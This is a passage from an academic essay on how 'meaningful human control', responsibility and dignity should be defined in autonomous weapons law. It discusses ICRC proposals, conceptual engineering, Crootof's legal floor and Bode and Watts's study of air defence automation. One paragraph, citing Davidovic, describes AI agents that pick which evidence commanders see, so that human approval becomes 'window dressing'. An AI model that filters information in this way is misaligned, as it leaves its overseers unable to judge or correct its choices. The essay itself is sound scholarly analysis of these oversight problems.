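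The ICRC gives three reasons. First, it finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks on civilians and on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Second, if armies developed the weapons, police forces might adopt them, although human rights law lets the police use force only as a last resort. Third, armed groups and criminals might acquire or modify them.

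Dignity is not among these grounds, although the ICRC did appeal to it in 2021, arguing that without human deliberation there is no recognition of the dignity of those targeted. Leaving it out makes tactical sense in a forum where several governments had objected to ethical language. The grounds also fit the proposal better than dignity does. The ban would forbid a drone that targets infantry but allow a munition that targets tanks, even though a tank's crew has the same dignity as soldiers on foot. The difference makes sense if the aim is to avoid mistakes, because a tank remains a military target from one hour to the next, whereas a soldier may surrender at any moment.

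The proposal is stricter than Heyns's position in one respect, because it would prohibit the small weapon he describes, which enters a building and recognises one commander, even if the alternative were to bomb the building with the civilians inside. The ICRC's second and third grounds are the best defence of this prohibition, since a device that can find one face in a crowded house would be just as useful to a secret police force or an assassin.

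On 25 August 2026, six days before the Group's final session, Guterres and the president of the ICRC jointly appealed to governments. They wrote of a responsibility to people suffering in today's wars and to future generations, who would ask whether leaders had acted while there was still a chance to set limits. They described the November review conference as the clearest path to negotiations on a binding instrument. The draft report then before the Group contained no ban on targeting people.

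## Should the words be redefined, or practice changed to fit them?

Suppose a government orders engineers to keep the munition in case 4 under human control. If control means that someone can stop the attack, they will fit a radio link. If it means that the munition reliably does what its user ordered, they will work on the sensor and may leave out the radio. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, argue that designers often overlook this choice. Because the possible meanings of a value such as control lead to different machines, somebody has to decide which meaning to build for.

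### Choosing what a word should mean

Philosophers call this kind of work conceptual engineering. Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, in *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, define it as introducing, eliminating or revising words and concepts. It aims to find the meaning a word ought to have, which may not be its current one. For example, to decide whether marriage can include same-sex couples, a lexicographer would look at how people use the word, while a conceptual engineer would ask what marriage is for. If its function is to give a special legal and social status to a range of close relationships, a definition that includes same-sex couples serves that function better than one that excludes them.

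One worry about redefining words is that anyone could avoid an awkward problem by changing the subject. Someone who decided that "just" means "hot" would not have a new theory of justice. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven answer that two definitions concern the same topic if they serve the same function in the given context. They would therefore start with a concept's function, ask whether it is a good one, and then look for the definition that serves it best.

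They suggest finding the function by methods such as one that the philosopher Miranda Fricker applied to blame. She starts from the plainest case, in which you wrong me and I tell you, with feeling, that you are at fault. She concludes that the point of doing this is to get you to see what happened partly from my side. If she is right, the families in case 4 would gain nothing by blaming the munition, which cannot see anything from their side. The officer can, even after a careful and reasonable launch. That is a reason to think the officer owes them a hearing, whether or not blame is fair.

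Sometimes the best choice may be to drop a concept. Elizabeth Anscombe thought that the moral "ought" made sense only to people who believed in a divine lawgiver, and wanted philosophers to give it up. Those who find "dignity" useless would drop that word too. Otherwise, a conceptual engineer can keep an existing definition, borrow one from another setting or make a new one. "Meaningful human command", which Hepworth and colleagues propose in place of control, borrows from the relationship between officers and their subordinates. "Meaningful human control" is a new compound of familiar words. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven warn that such compounds, "digital trust" for example, only look like borrowings, because nobody has yet settled what follows from them.

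They use autonomous weapons to show how much the choice of definition matters. Both definitions they compare make control necessary for responsibility. Under the definition they find in Sparrow's argument, a person controls an outcome only if that person can, or could, causally influence it. Under Himmelreich's, the outcome must follow the person's decisions in all relevantly similar situations. They conclude that Sparrow's definition arguably rules out fair blame for what any autonomous weapon does, while Himmelreich's allows it.

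Applied literally to case 4, the two definitions give nearly the opposite result. The officer meets the first condition by launching the munition, but not the second, since the munition might have found a truck first. Himmelreich's verdict follows only if the officer is responsible for imposing the risk, not for the loss of that particular bus. Sparrow's follows only if "influence" means direct influence after the weapon has begun to choose. Even philosophers trying to define control precisely can leave the important part to a word like "influence".

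Van de Poel, in *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters*, doubts that anyone can design every concept in this way. A specific concept has a clear function to design for. A generic one does not, and he thinks redesigning it is problematic for practical and normative reasons, though people can still try to change it indirectly by changing the concepts around it. Responsibility looks generic by this standard, because people use the word to settle whom to punish, who must explain, who pays and how to deter the next mistake. The philosopher Sven Nyholm ties responsibility to supervision, so that people who start, oversee and improve a machine's work are responsible for what it does even if they cannot fully predict it. Under his definition, somebody would certainly have to explain the attack on the bus, and the people best able to improve the munition would have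 a reason to do so, but it is much less clear whether anyone would deserve to go to prison.

### Leaving the words alone

Many lawyers see no need for any of this, because distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon and courts have had decades to interpret them. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol also requires states to review whether each new weapon would be lawful. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* argues that the newer phrase has yet to provide a clear and enforceable standard.

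Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, shows that states could sign the same treaty calling for meaningful human control while disagreeing about what the phrase requires. One state could take it to mean that a person must approve every strike, another that a person must only be able to veto a strike, and a third that writing the software is control enough. She also cites a warning from the 2015 Geneva talks that using the phrase as a legal test could weaken the law of targeting by making it more ambiguous.

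Crootof nevertheless wants to keep the term. States often agree on a vague principle first and work out the details later, as they did with the right to life, despite disagreeing about abortion and the death penalty. A vague term can also cover weapons that nobody has thought of yet. She would treat existing law as a floor, so that a duty of human control may add to the protection of civilians but never reduce it. A commander might, for example, be able to destroy a depot beside a village with either an accurate autonomous weapon or an artillery barrage that soldiers control more closely. If the barrage would kill more villagers, a rule that required it for the sake of human control would conflict with the duty to choose means that spare civilians. Crootof's floor would prevent the rule from requiring the barrage.

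The legal minimum does not close the gap that Roff and Moyes found, however, because existing law does not limit how long one attack may last or how wide an area it may cover. Without new definitions, each army can go on setting those limits for itself.

### New content for old words

Bell (2025), an American colonel, argues in *Navigating the Minefield*, a paper for the US Army War College, that traditional just war theory is not enough on its own because it developed around people deciding at human speed, and machines work at far greater speed and scale. He would add duties for weapons developers, such as anticipating indirect effects and consulting others who have a stake. He also wants the Pentagon to adopt an operational definition of meaningful human control that includes awareness of the situation, a system whose workings people can interpret, the ability to intervene and clear accountability.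 The requirements would become stricter as autonomy increases.

His main warning comes from the history of submarine warfare. When the First World War began, a warship had to stop and search a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. Submarines were vulnerable on the surface, and in February 1915 Germany began sinking merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. Later naval treaties restated the rule, but the United States, which had supported it, abandoned it against Japan in the Second World War.

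Bell concludes that governments give up norms under the pressure of war and that vague principles cannot regulate a new weapon. The history supports the first conclusion much better than the second, because the duty to get the crew to safety before sinking a ship was fairly precise. Submarines could seldom obey it without giving up their main advantage. At Nuremberg the judges found that Admiral Karl Dönitz had broken the rule, but they did not base his sentence on it, partly because the American navy had fought the same way in the Pacific. A precise definition of control could also fail under the pressure of war if it required a radio link where the enemy jams every signal.

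Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) derive their definition of human control from what people need it for, which is close to conceptual engineering. They base the human's roles on the three main objections to autonomous weapons, which concern the law of war, accountability and dignity. Human Rights Watch (2016) concludes, more strictly, that only a ban on fully autonomous weapons can guarantee meaningful control. It points out that disarmament law already prohibits several weapons that lack human control.

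New technology can also leave people without a suitable concept. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* (Hopster et al., 2023) distinguishes conceptual gaps, overlaps and misalignments. The munition that learns its own rules seems to cause a gap, because "guilty" is too strong a word for its careful users and "uninvolved" is too weak. Lawyers who apply only these existing words will therefore describe those users wrongly.

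### When practice rewrites the word

Armies can redefine control without publishing a definition, by using a weapon in a certain way until it seems normal. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argue that this has already happened with air defence. They catalogued the automated and autonomous features of 28 air defence systems, a class of weapon that at least 89 armed forces use. They also examined four systems involved in disasters, including the American Patriot and the systems that shot down Malaysia Airlines flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014 and a Ukrainian airliner over Iran in 2020.

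Bode and Watts found that as engineers gave more tasks to the machines, the operators changed from active controllers into passive supervisors. Their remaining job was small but "impossibly complex", because they had to judge within seconds whether a system they barely understood had made a mistake. After the disasters, armed forces changed some tactics but did not reconsider whether to automate so much. Bode and Watts infer that governments have silently accepted a lower standard of control while their diplomats debate the proper standard in Geneva. If those diplomats define control by what armies already do, they will write the lower standard into the treaty.

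The evidence supports part of their argument. The catalogue shows what the systems can do, not how well crews supervise them, and the four disasters reveal little about the many engagements and quiet watches that ended without one. The *Vincennes*, another of their cases, fits their argument poorly because its crew reportedly rejected correct information from the machine. But they have good grounds for saying that practice can set a standard nobody openly defended. They call for a treaty with firm limits and for governments to disclose how they use such systems. An operator would have to understand how the system chooses targets and what its weaknesses are, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices. Training would help, but they doubt it could make up for an impossible job.

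Davidovic sees a similar danger in AI agents that merge intelligence for commanders. She compares the person who gives final approval to a prosecutor who signs a charge against an innocent man because the police left out his alibi. When an agent selects the evidence this way, Davidovic calls the human signature "window dressing". She would have governments admit that control is missing at that point, rather than stretch the word to cover it, and rely more on other safeguards, including tougher testing and software limits that no language model can reinterpret.

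Lowering a standard is sometimes reasonable. Few people now object when a fighter pilot fires at an aircraft he cannot see, though a pilot in 1916 might have. Opponents of redefinition therefore need a way to tell sensible revisions from merely convenient ones.

### Four tests

A good definition should keep the concept's purpose, so a revision made for some other purpose is suspect. Davidovic lists four purposes that people have for human control: safety, responsibility, dignity and the stability of institutions. Hepworth and colleagues complain that the idea of meaningful control "hinders the realisation of military advantages". That may be true, as it is of most limits on weapons, but it is not a reason to think that "command" would serve any of the four purposes better.

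A new definition should also rule out at least one weapon, or one way of using a weapon, that some army would otherwise choose. The loosest reading Crootof describes fails this test, because it treats writing the software as enough, which puts every weapon with software under control. "Command" may rule out more than its proponents intend. Under the Australian doctrine they rely on, trust depends on competence at the assigned task, and a commander must make sure subordinates understand the problem. An officer who took this seriously could hardly "command" a munition that cannot understand why a bus is different from a truck.

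An outsider should also be able to check whether an army meets the definition. Nayak and colleagues try to make control over autonomous cyber weapons measurable by scoring how well a state can understand a system (weighted 0.25), predict it (0.25), override it (0.30), intervene in time (0.10) and audit it afterwards (0.10). The weights are illustrative, and they say they found no published study that measured what the weights should be. The pass mark is the total score of the weakest system that would still comply with the law of war.

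A system can fail one requirement completely and still pass on a weighted total if it does well on others. Suppose each score runs from 0 to 1, and the officer in case 4 understands and predicts the munition perfectly, but nobody can override it, nobody has time to intervene and it leaves no record. Its total is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the law required at least 0.4 on every scale, the pass mark would be 0.4, and the munition would pass despite failing three of the five requirements. Nayak and colleagues claim only that a system *below* the mark must break some rule, which is correct. But an inspector would have to check each score separately to know whether a system above the mark was acceptable.

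Finally, nobody should be able to meet the definition by a formality, such as a click, a signature or an officer's name printed on a launch order. This test often conflicts with the need for outside checks, because formalities are the easiest things to inspect. An inspector can verify a signature in a second, but needs interviews, records and perhaps planted errors to find out whether the signer knew anything.

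A definition can pass all four tests and still be too strict, so the tests are more useful for ruling out bad definitions than for choosing between good ones.

### Six definitions, four cases

The table applies one strict and one lenient definition of each concept to the four cases. The responsibility rows cover versions of the cases in which something went wrong, so that the mine killed a farmer in his lorry, the gun shot down a friendly aircraft, the officer approved a civilian as a target, or the munition hit the bus. The dignity rows cover enemy fighters whom the law allows the army to kill.

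| Definition | Case 1: mine under a road | Case 2: ship's gun | Case 3: list, 20 seconds a name | Case 4: munition, six-hour search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control, strict: a well-informed person decides on each target | No | No | No | No |
| Control, lenient: a person judged beforehand that the use would be lawful | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Responsibility, strict: somebody deserves blame | Probably | Only if somebody was careless | Probably | Only if somebody knew, or should have known, the risk |
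| Responsibility, lenient: somebody owes an explanation or payment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dignity, strict: a person decided that this individual should die | No | Nobody to kill | Yes, on paper | No |
| Dignity, lenient: a person deliberated at some stage | Yes | Nobody to kill | Yes | Yes |

Neither definition of control separates the four cases. The strict one excludes the ship's gun, which few people object to, along with the munition. The lenient one allows all four, including the mine. A government that wants to allow the gun and forbid the six-hour search needs a definition in between. The two weapons differ in how long each acts alone, how much can change in that time and whether civilians are likely to be nearby.

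Strict responsibility is surprisingly easy to apply to the mine. It is the crudest of the four weapons, but its behaviour is predictable. A soldier who lays one under a road that farmers still use, without warning them, knows that any heavy vehicle will set it off, and so has no excuse if it kills one of them. The munition's better sensors make it easier for its user to say that nobody expected it to hit a farmer. So an army that replaced mines with more discriminating weapons could kill fewer farmers, but a smaller share of the remaining deaths might be anyone's fault.

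In case 3, blame probably falls on the commanders who allowed 20 seconds for each name, because they could have known how little an officer can check in that time. Yet the case passes the strict test of dignity on paper, since a person approved each killing. Asaro requires someone to determine that each killing is legitimate, and he could fairly reply that a glance isn't enough to determine that. But then his test needs a standard for how much the person has to know, which people have already been arguing about under the name of control.

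Every weapon meets the lenient standard of responsibility, because a state can promise to explain and pay for the harm whichever weapon it used. The standard is therefore useful as a duty but does little to limit weapons. It would be stricter if the state had to give the explanation, not just promise one. The learning munition would then fail, because nobody could explain why it chose the bus. A mine might also fail if it exploded long after the unit that laid it had lost its maps.

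### Do the three concepts depend on each other?

Human Rights Watch expects that requiring human control would resolve "many of" the moral and legal concerns about these weapons. If human control also guaranteed responsibility and dignity, a treaty could regulate control without mentioning them.

Human control does not guarantee respect for dignity. A drone pilot might find a wounded enemy soldier crawling away without his rifle, follow him for ten minutes to enjoy his terror, and then kill him. The pilot would be in control by the strictest definition, because he chose the target, knew all the relevant facts and could have stopped at any moment, but he would not have respected the soldier's dignity.

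Control also doesn't guarantee that somebody is to blame. Suppose another crew watches a truck for two hours, sees uniformed men loading ammunition, confirms this with a second source and fires, not knowing that a family is hiding under the tarpaulin. The crew controlled the attack as fully as anyone can and may have done nothing wrong. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, accept that machines, too, can cause harm for which nobody deserves blame.

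Responsibility can exist without control if it means having to explain an attack or pay for the harm. Under Crootof's strict liability, the state would compensate the bus passengers' families even if none of its people could have prevented the attack. Blame is harder to separate from control. When someone who did not control the attack seems to be to blame, that person usually controlled something earlier, such as the launch, the length of the search or the purchase of a munition without a radio.

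Responsibility and dignity mostly depend on control, but people can have control without them. Blame requires control over something, and the strict definition of dignity requires that a person choose the victim, which is a form of control. Someone who defines dignity by the right to surrender, or by freedom from humiliation, does not require a person to choose the victim and could accept a machine that reliably recognised a surrender.

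"Control" is the riskiest of the three words to redefine. If writing the software counts as control, an army can say that humans chose every soldier the munition kills, and the strict objection from dignity disappears without anyone having answered it. The officer who launched the munition is also worse off. Lack of control is one of the main excuses a person can offer for a death, and a definition loose enough to permit the munition would take that excuse away.
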